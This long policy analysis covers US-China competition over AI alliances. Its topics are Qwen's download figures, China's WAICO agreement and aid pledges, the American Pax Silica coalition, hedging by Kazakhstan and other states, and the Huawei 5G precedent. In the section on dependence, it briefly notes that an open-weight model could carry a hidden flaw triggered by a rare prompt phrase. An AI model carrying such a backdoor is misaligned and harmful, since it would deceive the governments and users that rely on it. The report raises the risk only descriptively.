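TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* corrects Alibaba's download figure for Qwen using Hugging Face's own count. Alibaba's figure is almost 50% higher, though TNW puts the gap at about a third. It also covers a shorter period, so Alibaba is claiming 500 million downloads a month against Hugging Face's 290 million. Downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, could explain much of the difference. On Hugging Face's numbers alone, Qwen had nearly five times as many downloads as Google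 and nine times as many as Meta.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face records a download when a computer requests certain files from its servers. A company whose system fetches a model every time it restarts could produce thousands of downloads, while a ministry that fetches it once and uses it to serve a million farmers might produce one. According to TNW, Hugging Face warns that its count leaves out private installations, copies from other platforms and use through a developer's paid service.

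Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, 华尔街见闻 reports. People and machines downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search engines compare texts, 1.55 billion times in seven months, about three-quarters as often as the whole Qwen family. Its popularity shows that it is useful, but has little to do with who leads in AI.

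Derivatives, the new versions that developers make from an existing model, are somewhat better evidence because producing one takes work. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in the summer, 2.6 times Meta's total, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. By the end of November there were over 170,000, which fits that rate. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. Many derivatives are only compressed or reformatted copies, so even the lower counts overstate the number of new products.

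Other measures also favour Chinese models. Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads with derivatives, performance and market share, and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. According to Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), Chinese models accounted for over 45% of 2025 downloads of recent models. According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most popular models in the summer of 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers compare prices closely, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere.

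This is strong evidence that developers use Chinese open models heavily. It is much weaker evidence of diplomatic success, because the totals do not show how many users are governments or how many are in WAICO countries.

### Training places, cooperation centres and cloud services

Xi Jinping made three promises in Shanghai on 17 July, reported in Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will develop centres for applying AI with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

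The training programme is small. If China divided the places equally among some 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year. Salvemini, in *Two Symphonies, One World*, calls the promises "crumbs" in budgetary terms and thinks they are meant to show that China will bring AI to countries the American system does not reach. Forty trained people over five years could still help a small country with hardly any AI engineers. How much they help would depend largely on whether they spend a year at a Chinese university or take a one-week course, and Xi did not specify which.

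Jason Slater of the UN Industrial Development Organization welcomed the plan, describing the places as closely aligned with his agency's aims, according to CCTV Finance's *“China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026).

Xi did not reserve any of this for WAICO's signatories. The six groups include several Pax Silica countries. Singapore and the Philippines belong to ASEAN, India to BRICS, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar to the Arab League. China can therefore court countries on the American side without asking them to leave it. But governments also have less reason to join WAICO, since they may get the training without joining.

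At the same conference, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published an action plan for AI cooperation. It covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. CCTV Finance links this plan and a separate one on AI ethics to "inclusive access to AI computing power". Such access could be China's most valuable offer to a country without data centres, but neither source gives the amount of computing power China would share, the recipients or a timetable.

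The agency also published a collection of successful AI projects in more than 20 countries. The collection is better evidence of delivery than a plan is, but a government agency collecting its own country's successes has little reason to include projects that failed after a year.

Chinese companies also sell services abroad. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, a reach that many of its rivals lack. Huawei supplies equipment to several developing countries and wants to sell them AI chips. Chips are probably the hardest part of the offer to deliver in quantity, because American controls restrict China's own supply and foreign customers must compete with Chinese laboratories for those chips.

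| Offer | Provider | Commitment | Known delivery by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Companies | Only for particular models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro | Downloads in the billions |
| Training | Government | 5,000 places over five years | Unclear |
| Centres for applying AI | Government | Cooperation with six regional groups | Unclear |
| MAZU weather warnings | Government | Use in 30 countries | Unclear |
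| AI cooperation plan | Government | Work in eight areas | Plan and collection of past projects published |
| Cloud services | Companies | Commercial contracts | Alibaba sells Qwen in Southeast Asia and Africa |

The government's promises are less than five months old, so it is too early to call them broken. The companies have delivered much more but have promised little about future models. TNW notes that Alibaba already wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

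### Digital sovereignty

China's argument about sovereignty has changed since Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative, as Stanciuc quotes it, asked countries to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when they supply AI products and services abroad. This principle restrains sellers, and on a natural reading it means that any foreign company running a government's cloud, American or Chinese, should follow local law and stay out of local politics.

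China's position paper on cyber governance, released on 23 July 2026, asserts a broader right. It says countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and each may "independently choose" its own path in developing digital technology. This principle also protects buyers, including against objections from a third country. Three weeks before Reuters revealed the State Department's draft letter, China took the paper to a UN meeting in New York on information technology security. Chinese diplomats therefore already had an answer when journalists asked about the letter in August.

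In his speech of 17 July, six days before the position paper, Xi talked about development, safety and culture. The full Chinese text published by Xinhua does not contain the word "sovereignty". Xi encouraged open-source AI and called for systems that always stay under human control. He said that AI should not erode countries' distinct cultures, and asked for help for the Global South so that AI does not create "new historical injustice". He also opposed placing one country's security above that of others. A finance minister in a poor country may well find this more appealing than the position paper, because a right to choose is of little use if the country cannot afford any of the options.

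The two texts partly conflict. A government that bans Chinese equipment from its data centres is choosing its own path, as the paper allows, but if it cites national security, it is also doing what Xi criticised. A consistent doctrine would have to allow both the ban and a country's decision to join Pax Silica and leave WAICO.

The right in the position paper also belongs to states, so a government could use it to defend censorship or mass surveillance against foreign criticism. According to Stanciuc, Europeans mostly use the same phrase to mean control over their infrastructure and data rather than a right to be left alone by other governments.

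Open-weight models complicate this idea of state control. Once a developer publishes the weights, a newspaper or an opposition party can download them as easily as a ministry can, and the government cannot readily take them back. A state that wants to supervise its citizens' use of AI might find a closed service easier to control, because it could pressure a single provider.

### Whether free models create a new dependence

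Salvemini argues that open weights create "a quiet and durable dependency". An Indonesian ministry or a Nigerian bank that adapts a Chinese model and builds its services on it has no licence contract to renew, but the model becomes a technical standard in the country's digital infrastructure. Its developer then influences what others build for years.

The risk is real, but it is smaller for models than for telephone networks or power stations. Most language models take in text and return text, so engineers can often replace one with another without rebuilding the whole service, though they would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, which could take weeks. Many companies already use several models at once, sending easy tasks to cheap ones and difficult tasks to expensive ones, as 龙 describes. Nvidia released a free tool for this in August.

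Governments can also get free American models, although Salvemini imagines a poor country choosing between an expensive American model and a free Chinese one. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning a day later. Each has about 30 billion parameters and can run on local hardware. By late November, developers had downloaded Muse Glimmer 1.25 million times and the Nvidia model 2.44 million times, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). Both totals are small compared with Qwen's, but a ministry needs only one good model, which doesn't have to be the most downloaded.

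American developers themselves depend on Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only compressed or converted for particular chips. These developers evidently do not think that starting from Chinese weights gives a Chinese company control over their products.

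I find a different version of the objection more convincing, because it concerns what users cannot see.

None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Engineers can inspect the weights, but these are billions of unlabeled numbers. If a model repeated China's official position on Taiwan, testers would probably notice and could retrain it. A flaw that appeared only when a prompt contained a rare phrase would be much harder to find. American open-weight models have the same problem, so a government's choice between Chinese and American models depends partly on which developer it trusts.

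A government is most dependent when it does not run the model itself. A ministry that uses Qwen through Alibaba's cloud sends its data to a Chinese company and, like a customer of a closed American model, can lose access overnight. It could switch to another provider and run the same weights there, but only if it had prepared and the provider had enough chips.

Standards could also tie countries to Chinese suppliers for longer than any single model would. If WAICO's members adopted technical rules for data centres that Chinese companies already met, other suppliers would have to pay to adapt, and governments might stop considering them. Defenders of WAICO can answer that members would vote on such rules and that shared standards can make it easier to switch suppliers. That answer is convincing if the standards are open and several companies can meet them, but much weaker if most members lack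 the engineers to judge a Chinese draft.

### What limits on foreign access would change

China's offer would change if its government restricted foreign access to the best models. Reuters reported in August 2026 that it was considering such limits, and TNW wrote that Beijing had "been weighing curbs". Neither report is evidence of a decision. Moonshot still promised in October to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and at the end of November Chinese models still held most of the top places in Hugging Face's popularity ranking, according to 凤凰网.

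The government's reasons are unclear. It may worry, as American officials do, about what attackers could do with the strongest models. It may also dislike American companies building on Chinese work for free.

Limits could include a ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models, a delay before publication, or restrictions on foreign customers of Chinese cloud services. None of these would recall the weights people already have. Copies exist on computers around the world, and the Apache and MIT licences allow anyone who has one to share it.

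Curbs that applied only to the best models would probably leave Qwen with most of its reach, though TNW expects curbs to take that reach away. Models above 70 billion parameters account for 3% of Hugging Face's downloads in 2026. Small versions of Qwen2.5 alone had more than 750 million downloads in 2025, by Praas and colleagues' count, and Alibaba could keep most of its audience by continuing to publish small models. Moonshot would suffer far more, since 88% of its downloads are of models above 70 billion parameters.

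The effect on a foreign government would depend on the task. The farm advice service could run on an older model for years. A national cybersecurity agency would fall further behind with every new release, and would have to ask either Beijing or Washington for access to a better model.

Limits on releasing models would also weaken China's diplomatic argument. Xi urged other countries to encourage open-source AI and to oppose stretching the concept of national security. If his own government withheld models on security grounds, American diplomats could reasonably reply that both powers treat their best AI the same way, and China would have to compete mainly on price.

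Governments that fear such limits can prepare cheaply by storing model weights now and looking later for the chips to run them. Even the weights of Kimi K3 fit on an ordinary hard drive.

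## Countries that deal with both sides

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have signed both the WAICO Agreement and the Pax Silica Declaration. Many more governments want technology from both powers. Among them, Indonesia has signed only the Chinese agreement, India has signed only the American declaration, and Saudi Arabia has signed neither.

### Where the lists overlap

Lists of the Pax Silica countries differ slightly, but Kazakhstan is the only WAICO signatory on any of them. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published on the first day of the June summit, leaves out Chile, El Salvador and Panama, and some later lists add Paraguay and Portugal. None of these five is a known WAICO signatory. Neither are Canada, Estonia and Taiwan, which Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) lists as Pax Silica observers.

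WAICO's unidentified 38th signatory could be a second country in both groups. This is unlikely, because American officials were already worried about Kazakhstan and would have noticed another case. Assel Bitabar still counted only one such country in late October, in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

Kazakhstan also appears to be the only country to have signed both the AI Opportunity Statement and the WAICO Agreement. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Statement and the Pax Silica Declaration on the same day, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Bahrain signed the Statement without joining Pax Silica, and Armenia seems to have done the same, judging by PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia, U.S. sign AI cooperation statement* (2026). Neither is known to have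 signed the WAICO Agreement. In August, Reuters also knew of no overlap besides Kazakhstan.

| Country | WAICO Agreement | Pax Silica Declaration | Dealings with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Signed July 2026 | Signed June 2026 | American chips, American and Chinese partners for its models |
| Indonesia | Signed July 2026 | Not signed | Wants to take part in both |
| Singapore | Considering | Founder, December 2025 | Hosts American AI companies |
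| Saudi Arabia | Not signed | Not signed | American chips, a Chinese open model |
| India | Not signed | Signed February 2026 | American chips, Chinese electronics |
| France | Not signed | Only the EU has signed | Tries to build its own models |

### Hedging, and why Kazakhstan does it

Political scientists call this behaviour *hedging*, a term from finance, where an investor limits the damage from one bet by placing another that pays off if the first fails. A hedging government keeps useful ties with two rival powers so that it does not depend on either. Unlike a neutral government, which might refuse to sign either text, it may sign both. But it has to maintain two sets of suppliers and contacts, and each power trusts it a little less.

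Kazakhstan has dealt with both sides since the 1990s through what it calls a "multi-vector" foreign policy. The Belfer Center (2026) describes the current version as "double-hedging". Kazakhstan leans towards China to protect itself from Russia, and towards the United States, the EU, Turkey, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf countries to protect itself from both neighbours. The Belfer Center believes that the country's survival has depended on the success of this policy since Russia invaded Ukraine.

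Kazakhstan's interest in WAICO therefore goes beyond AI. It has long borders with China and Russia, which have both signed the agreement and approved it at home, and it would not want to be the first to withdraw. Pax Silica includes most of the partners that Kazakhstan uses to balance these neighbours. Kazakh diplomats regard combining the two commitments as ordinary policy, although American diplomats see them as incompatible.

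### How Kazakhstan came to sign both texts

In Beijing in September 2025, after a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit in Tianjin, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev publicly backed China's plan for an AI organisation, as Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan* reported. The United States admitted Kazakhstan to Pax Silica nine months later. American officials could have raised the matter before Madiyev signed the Declaration on 25 June 2026. Either they did not expect the Chinese plan to amount to much, or they wanted Kazakhstan's minerals enough to overlook it.

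Madiyev expected Pax Silica to bring investment and technology for making semiconductors and batteries and processing minerals, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). When Under Secretary Helberg welcomed Kazakhstan, he cited its mineral reserves and its place on the Middle Corridor, a trade route from Central Asia to Europe across the Caspian Sea.

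Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO Agreement in Shanghai. The next day Tokayev gave a speech at the World AI Conference, which he opened in Mandarin. He said that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." The Chinese hosts made a point of honouring him. RUSI notes that he stood at Xi's right for the group photograph, sat next to Xi, and spoke before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General.

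Tokayev has domestic reasons for wanting more than that. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its governments have promised for decades to diversify the economy. Since 2025 Tokayev has set up an AI ministry and an AI council that he chairs, and an AI law took effect in January 2026. He wants AI to make the state more efficient and to become an export industry, which explains the interest in data centres.

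Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both groups was not a mistake, but that Kazakh officials probably did not expect the United States to draw a "red line". That seems right, since the Declaration contains no hint of one.

### What Kazakhstan sells and what it needs

Kazakhstan's strongest asset is uranium. It mined about 40% of the world's supply in 2025 and provided 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also produces copper, titanium and beryllium, and its Ulba plant makes nuclear fuel pellets. Projects for two of the minerals that attract the most attention, gallium and tungsten, don't supply anything yet. The gallium plant, with a planned capacity of 15 tonnes a year,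 has a long-term buyer in Japan's Mitsubishi, and the United States is backing the tungsten mine.

Cheap electricity is the second asset. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, to build a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The plan calls for $10 billion of investment and 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's newest designs. Construction has begun, and the minister wants the first 186 megawatts running in 2027.

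The valley would need American approval for 100,000 processors, nearly three times the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorised for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025. Kazakhstan has already had to wait for an American licence before it could launch its first national supercomputer. Both of the country's supercomputers now run on Nvidia's H200 chips.

American companies are also involved in Kazakhstan's AI software. KazLLM and Sherkala, the main Kazakh-language models, adapt models whose weights Meta published, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud from Astana. Teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence. But AlemLLM, another national model, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026).

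China's overall economic role in Kazakhstan is easier to measure than its part in Kazakh AI. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn between them* (2026). The US consul general in Almaty, Peter Kaufman, said in September that American and Kazakh companies had made agreements worth $17 billion over the past year, according to Birbayeva's *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says* (2026).

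The Chinese figure is a year's investment across the whole economy, while the American one counts agreements, including some that may never lead to any spending. The sixfold gap therefore does not show that American money matters six times as much. The $10 billion for Ekibastuz is also a maximum, for a project that has barely started.

### What Kazakhstan would gain and lose by choosing

The table sets out Kazakhstan's three main options if American officials insisted on a choice.

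| Option | What Kazakhstan would keep | What it would lose or put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in both | Suppliers on both sides and a future vote in WAICO | American trust, and possibly chip licences |
| Leave WAICO | Its place in Pax Silica and access to Chinese open models | A vote on WAICO's rules and some Chinese goodwill |
| Leave Pax Silica | A future vote in WAICO and the chips already installed | Pax Silica projects, and possibly chip licences |

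Leaving WAICO would be legally simple for Kazakhstan, because it is not known to have ratified the treaty. Kazakhstan would also lose little immediately, since WAICO has published no programmes and China offers its open models and training places to non-members too. The Times of Central Asia points out that Kazakhstan's summary of the treaty mentions no commitments on computing access, data sharing or procurement.

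The political damage from withdrawing would be much greater. Kazakhstan signed during a presidential visit, so leaving would embarrass Tokayev as well as Xi. China is one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners and could slow investment or border traffic without giving a reason. But Chinese officials would have trouble defending open retaliation, because they said publicly in August that every country may choose its own partners.

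Kazakhstan would also lose little at first by leaving Pax Silica. The coalition had no confirmed spending by mid-November, and American reactors would still need uranium. Saudi Arabia has obtained advanced chips without joining, but American officials might treat a country that left under Chinese influence very differently. The licences for Ekibastuz would be the obvious target. No Chinese supplier could easily replace 100,000 Nvidia processors, because China is short of advanced chips itself.

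Kazakhstan would therefore lose little by giving up either membership, and the danger is how China or the United States would react. If it cared only about AI, it should probably leave WAICO, since it can get Chinese models anyway and cannot get American chips elsewhere. But its officials also have to consider its neighbours, and on that ground alone it should leave Pax Silica, so staying in both for as long as possible is a sensible policy.

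Some Kazakh analysts think the American side has the weaker bargaining position. Zamir Karazhanov, a political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that pressure on Kazakhstan would fail (*Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, 2026). He considers his country closer to the Chinese approach because China offers open source without restrictions while American companies are moving away from it. He is right that Chinese companies publish more of their best models. But Kazakhstan's two main language models are built on American weights, Meta and Nvidia each published a new open-weight model the month of his interview, and the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access.

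A compromise is possible. At the Hudson Institute in January, Helberg was asked about countries with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan. He distinguished minerals from chipmaking and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". Kazakhstan could make a similar distinction by limiting its role in WAICO to training and policy and keeping Chinese equipment out of the Ekibastuz data centres. It has already tightened its controls on *dual-use goods*, which have civilian and military applications, and introduced an electronic system for tracking them.

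Helberg's distinction helps Kazakhstan less than it did in January. Supplying uranium and copper poses few risks to American technology, but hosting 100,000 advanced chips puts a country in the most sensitive category. The more Tokayev's plans succeed, the more reason American officials will have to ask who else has access to the chips.

### What Kazakh officials have said since August

No Kazakh official is known to have commented publicly on the draft letter, but American officials may have raised the matter directly. Azattyq Asia, citing the news site Cronos.Asia, reports that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The Kazakh reply is unknown. If the report is accurate, the American demand reached Kazakhstan, the country it most concerned,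 within about two weeks of the leak, whether or not anyone sent the letter.

Around the same time, Tokayev told the Chinese state agency Xinhua in an interview that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access to AI was in tune with China's, and he called WAICO a significant step towards coordinating countries' efforts. The praise is weak evidence of his private view, because a president speaking to Chinese state media on the eve of a summit with Xi would hardly criticise a Chinese initiative. But he chose to mention that Kazakhstan had joined WAICO when he could have left it out.

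Practical cooperation with China also continued. On 18 August, four days after the leak, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). They are also working on specialised models for managing water. Eurasianet takes this as a sign that Kazakhstan does not intend to comply. But scientists usually negotiate such agreements for months, so the letter probably had little effect on the timing. Still, nobody in Astana thought the leak important enough to postpone the signing.

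Kazakh officials did just as much to please the United States. In early October Kazakhtelecom signed another agreement with Firebird's local company on building a data centre. Tokayev accepted President Trump's invitation to the G20 summit in Miami in December, although Kazakhstan is not a member. Kaufman said in September that the relationship had "never been stronger", weeks after Kapur's reported warning.

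Allen Alekeyev argues that Kazakhstan gives the United States and China different roles. It offers to help the United States promote the Washington Model, a set of voluntary AI safety rules that six American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September. It offers China its participation in a new institution. Kazakhstan also wants to host its own discussions, and on 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan led a meeting on AI security that other Central Asian leaders attended. This is a clever use of limited means, but hosting talks does not remove Kazakhstan's dependence on outside suppliers for chips.

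On 9 November Alekeyev described Kazakhstan as still in both groups, and no later report contradicts this. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November. In early December, therefore, it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration but was outside the coalition's inner group. It had also signed the WAICO Agreement but was not yet known to have ratified it.

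### Indonesia and Uzbekistan

Indonesia shares some of Kazakhstan's advantages, including nickel and copper, and has a far larger domestic market. It signed the WAICO Agreement on the first day but has not joined Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters in Hong Kong that the country "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system, AsiaOne reported.

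The American demand affects Indonesia differently, because Indonesia has no Pax Silica membership to lose. Its officials would have to decide whether joining later was worth giving up WAICO. At present it probably is not, since Pax Silica has delivered few projects and American companies can buy Indonesian nickel without it. Membership would be more attractive if it came with chip licences or a large data centre. If American officials held to the rule, they would be turning away the world's fourth most populous country over a treaty that may not be in force.

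Uzbekistan signed the WAICO Agreement in July and also wants closer cooperation with the United States on AI. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, spoke at a technology forum ten days after the leak. According to Eurasianet, he said that American companies offered cutting-edge chips and models, that China offered much cheaper open models, and that "we would like to have access to both".

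Khodjaev's government could get all the products he mentioned without signing anything, as long as American officials licensed the chips. The draft letter was about membership. Neither it nor the October statement specifies whether those officials would license fewer chips for a WAICO country, which is what Uzbek officials most need to know.

### Singapore

Singapore may be a harder case for the United States than Kazakhstan. It was one of the seven countries that founded Pax Silica, but in October AsiaOne reported that it was also considering joining WAICO. Three weeks later it signed the San Francisco declaration, which Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* notes creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. None of the provisions reported so far mentions WAICO, so signing the declaration did not settle whether Singapore will join.

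WAICO probably appeals to Singapore because of its rules. The city has plenty of engineers and capital, so it hardly needs Chinese training courses. American AI companies are expanding there, and Anthropic is opening an office. But Singapore depends on trade with both China and the United States and would suffer if they adopted incompatible standards. As a WAICO member, it could argue against such standards in the Council, and its expertise would give it more influence than its size suggests.

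"Considering" may also be a polite way to avoid refusing. It does Singapore no harm, pleases Chinese diplomats and gives American ones a reason to stay attentive. A cautious government could keep considering for years, or ask to be an observer. If American officials objected even to observer status, Singaporean officials could point out that they are there to keep WAICO's standards compatible with everyone else's.

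If Singapore did join, the State Department would have to choose between excluding a founder of Pax Silica and admitting that its rule has exceptions. Singapore has an important chip industry and one of the world's busiest ports, so its departure would hurt the supply chains that Pax Silica is meant to protect. But if the department made an exception for Singapore, excluding only Kazakhstan would look arbitrary.

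### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia works with both sides but has joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Middle East AI News names only Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as Gulf signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, presented a platform built on an open model from a Chinese company. Humain also has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power.

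Using different suppliers for different layers of AI limits the pressure either power can apply. If China withheld its next models, Humain could switch to another open model. The United States has more influence because Humain cannot get comparable chips elsewhere in large numbers.

American officials would also find it harder to object. Saudi Arabia has not signed a declaration that they could accuse it of betraying, and running a Chinese model on a Saudi computer does not by itself give a Chinese company access to the computer's chips. Officials could still make a ban on Chinese models a condition of the next licence. That would be much more intrusive than asking a government to stay out of an organisation, and it would deprive Nvidia's customers of some of the software that makes its chips worth buying.

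Few countries can copy this approach. Saudi Arabia can buy chips in large quantities, has cheap energy and is an important American partner in the Gulf. A country without these advantages may have to sign something just to get a meeting.

### India

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026 and has stayed out of WAICO. The San Francisco declaration put it in the American coalition's inner group. But in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Konark Bhandari (2026), a fellow at Carnegie India, expects India to keep hedging "against any crippling dependence on the United States for critical technologies".

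Indian officials have a recent reason for caution. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the second tier of its chip rule, so companies needed licences to sell it advanced processors. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later. India now runs much of its AI on Nvidia and Google processors, and its government has seen how quickly the terms of access can change. Bhandari advises American diplomats to promise that they will not arbitrarily withdraw technology once India has adopted it. The restrictions on Anthropic's models a few months later strengthened the case for such a promise.

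India hedges against the United States by developing its own models and leading its own diplomacy rather than through WAICO, presumably because it has a disputed border with China and little wish to join an organisation based in Shanghai. At its AI summit in February, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a joint declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). That is more than twice the number of countries that have signed the WAICO Agreement, although endorsing a declaration commits a government to much less than joining a treaty.

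India's electronics industry still uses many Chinese products, and Bhandari thinks Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware for AI, if Chinese suppliers have any to spare. The government might ban such equipment, but Bhandari expects it would do so for its own reasons, as it did when it kept Huawei out of India's telephone networks. A ban would give American officials the result they wanted, but it would not be evidence that India would follow them the next time.

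### France

France is trying to rely less on American and Chinese AI models. Its best-known AI company, the Paris start-up Mistral, develops its own models, many of them with open weights. A French ministry that uses a Mistral model can negotiate with a developer that is subject to French law. The EU has signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but France has not signed it in its own name and does not belong to WAICO.

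This protection costs more than hedging. Kazakhstan can use two foreign suppliers for little more than the price of one, while France has to sustain an industry that competes with much richer American companies. France is also only partly independent, because Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips. If the United States stopped selling them, existing French models would keep working but would soon fall behind.

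Because France has a domestic developer, it could turn down a poor offer for an American or Chinese model and use a French one for most government work, even if that model was somewhat weaker. Kazakhstan has taken a similar but cheaper approach by adapting foreign open-weight models to the Kazakh language. It owns the resulting models, but it would struggle to build the next generation from scratch.

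### Whether hedging gives countries bargaining power

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls these governments "swing countries", after the voters who decide close elections. China needs them because it has few allies to build a coalition from. According to AsiaOne's summary of Chan's view, this gives them power. The United States needs them less, but it does not want them to side with China. A country that could plausibly move either way has more to offer than one that has already committed itself, so it can ask both for better terms.

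China and the United States both seem to be courting Kazakhstan. Xi seated Tokayev beside him in Shanghai, and Trump invited him to the G20. It is harder to show that hedging brought Kazakhstan better terms. The Ekibastuz agreements date from June, before Kazakhstan signed the WAICO Agreement, and American interest in its minerals is older than Pax Silica. Both powers may be courting the country simply for its natural resources.

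Minerals also give a country less power than its share of the market suggests. Buyers can develop other mines within a few years, and the seller needs the income in the meantime. Most of the profit in AI goes to the companies that design the chips and models. A government can improve its position by insisting on local processing, as Kazakhstan does, but the factories need foreign money and technology, which makes the country more dependent again.

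Freddy Jönsson, who chairs a Swedish defence foundation, thinks by contrast that the room for hedging is shrinking. For decades, he says, countries could trade with China, rely on American technology and security guarantees, and stay politically somewhere in between. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard's Davis Center, agrees that "everyone is hedging" but thinks Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot".

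This argument is stronger for AI than for oil or grain. A country can sell copper to both powers without either learning anything about the other. But a data centre holds chips that one power wants to keep from the other, so its owner has to know who has access. If armies and intelligence services also use the data centre, the supplier will want a say in who builds the next part. The infrastructure that governments choose now may therefore tie them to one side within ten years.

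The evidence up to December favours Chan. American officials had objected to Kazakhstan's double membership for more than three months without visibly punishing the country, and Indonesia, Singapore and Uzbekistan felt free to say they wanted both or might join both. But the draft letter and the October statement show that American officials want to end this freedom, and they have not yet had to decide on anything as valuable to Kazakhstan as the licences for Ekibastuz's processors. That decision will probably come in 2027, when the first part of the site is due to open. WAICO's founding agreement may well have entered into force by then, and Chinese officials will be asking when Kazakhstan plans to ratify it.

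## Whether making countries choose works: 5G networks and the Asian infrastructure bank

The United States has tried at least twice before to keep other countries away from a Chinese venture. In 2015 the Obama administration discouraged allies from joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development lender that China was setting up in Beijing, but the effort failed within weeks. From 2018 American officials pressed governments to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. Many allies did restrict Huawei, though slowly and often for their own reasons.

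### The campaign against Huawei

Huawei makes the radio equipment and central systems that run mobile networks. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the company to spy through these networks or shut them down. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) describes both as feasible, partly because a network depends on its supplier for years of maintenance, but notes that there is no proof of deliberate backdoors.

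Australia excluded Huawei in August 2018, and American officials then toured the world asking others to do the same. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using Huawei equipment could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. The American ambassador in Berlin made the same threat to Germany, which did not ban Huawei. According to Rühlig, the threat turned out to be empty. China's ambassador also threatened "consequences" if Germany excluded the company, which many Germans understood as a reference to their car industry. In January 2020, the EU tried to satisfy both sides with 5G guidelines that recommended restrictions on risky suppliers but did not call for a ban, which Fortune (2020) called a "fudge".

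In August 2020 the State Department launched the Clean Network, a programme that recruited governments and phone companies willing to avoid suppliers they did not trust. Its member count grew quickly. Bloomberg's *U.S. Sees More Support for ‘Clean Network’ Plan to Counter China* reported 49 countries in October, and a US government article, *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data*, counted 53 countries and 180 phone companies in late November. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, named after the under secretary who ran the programme, gives final totals of 60 countries and 200 companies. The member countries already made up about two-thirds of the world economy in October, so later recruits added little to that share.

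Some of these commitments did not last. Telefónica's chief executive said in 2020 that its Spanish network was "fully clean", but in late 2024 the company renewed a Huawei contract for the core of its 5G network until 2030, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026).

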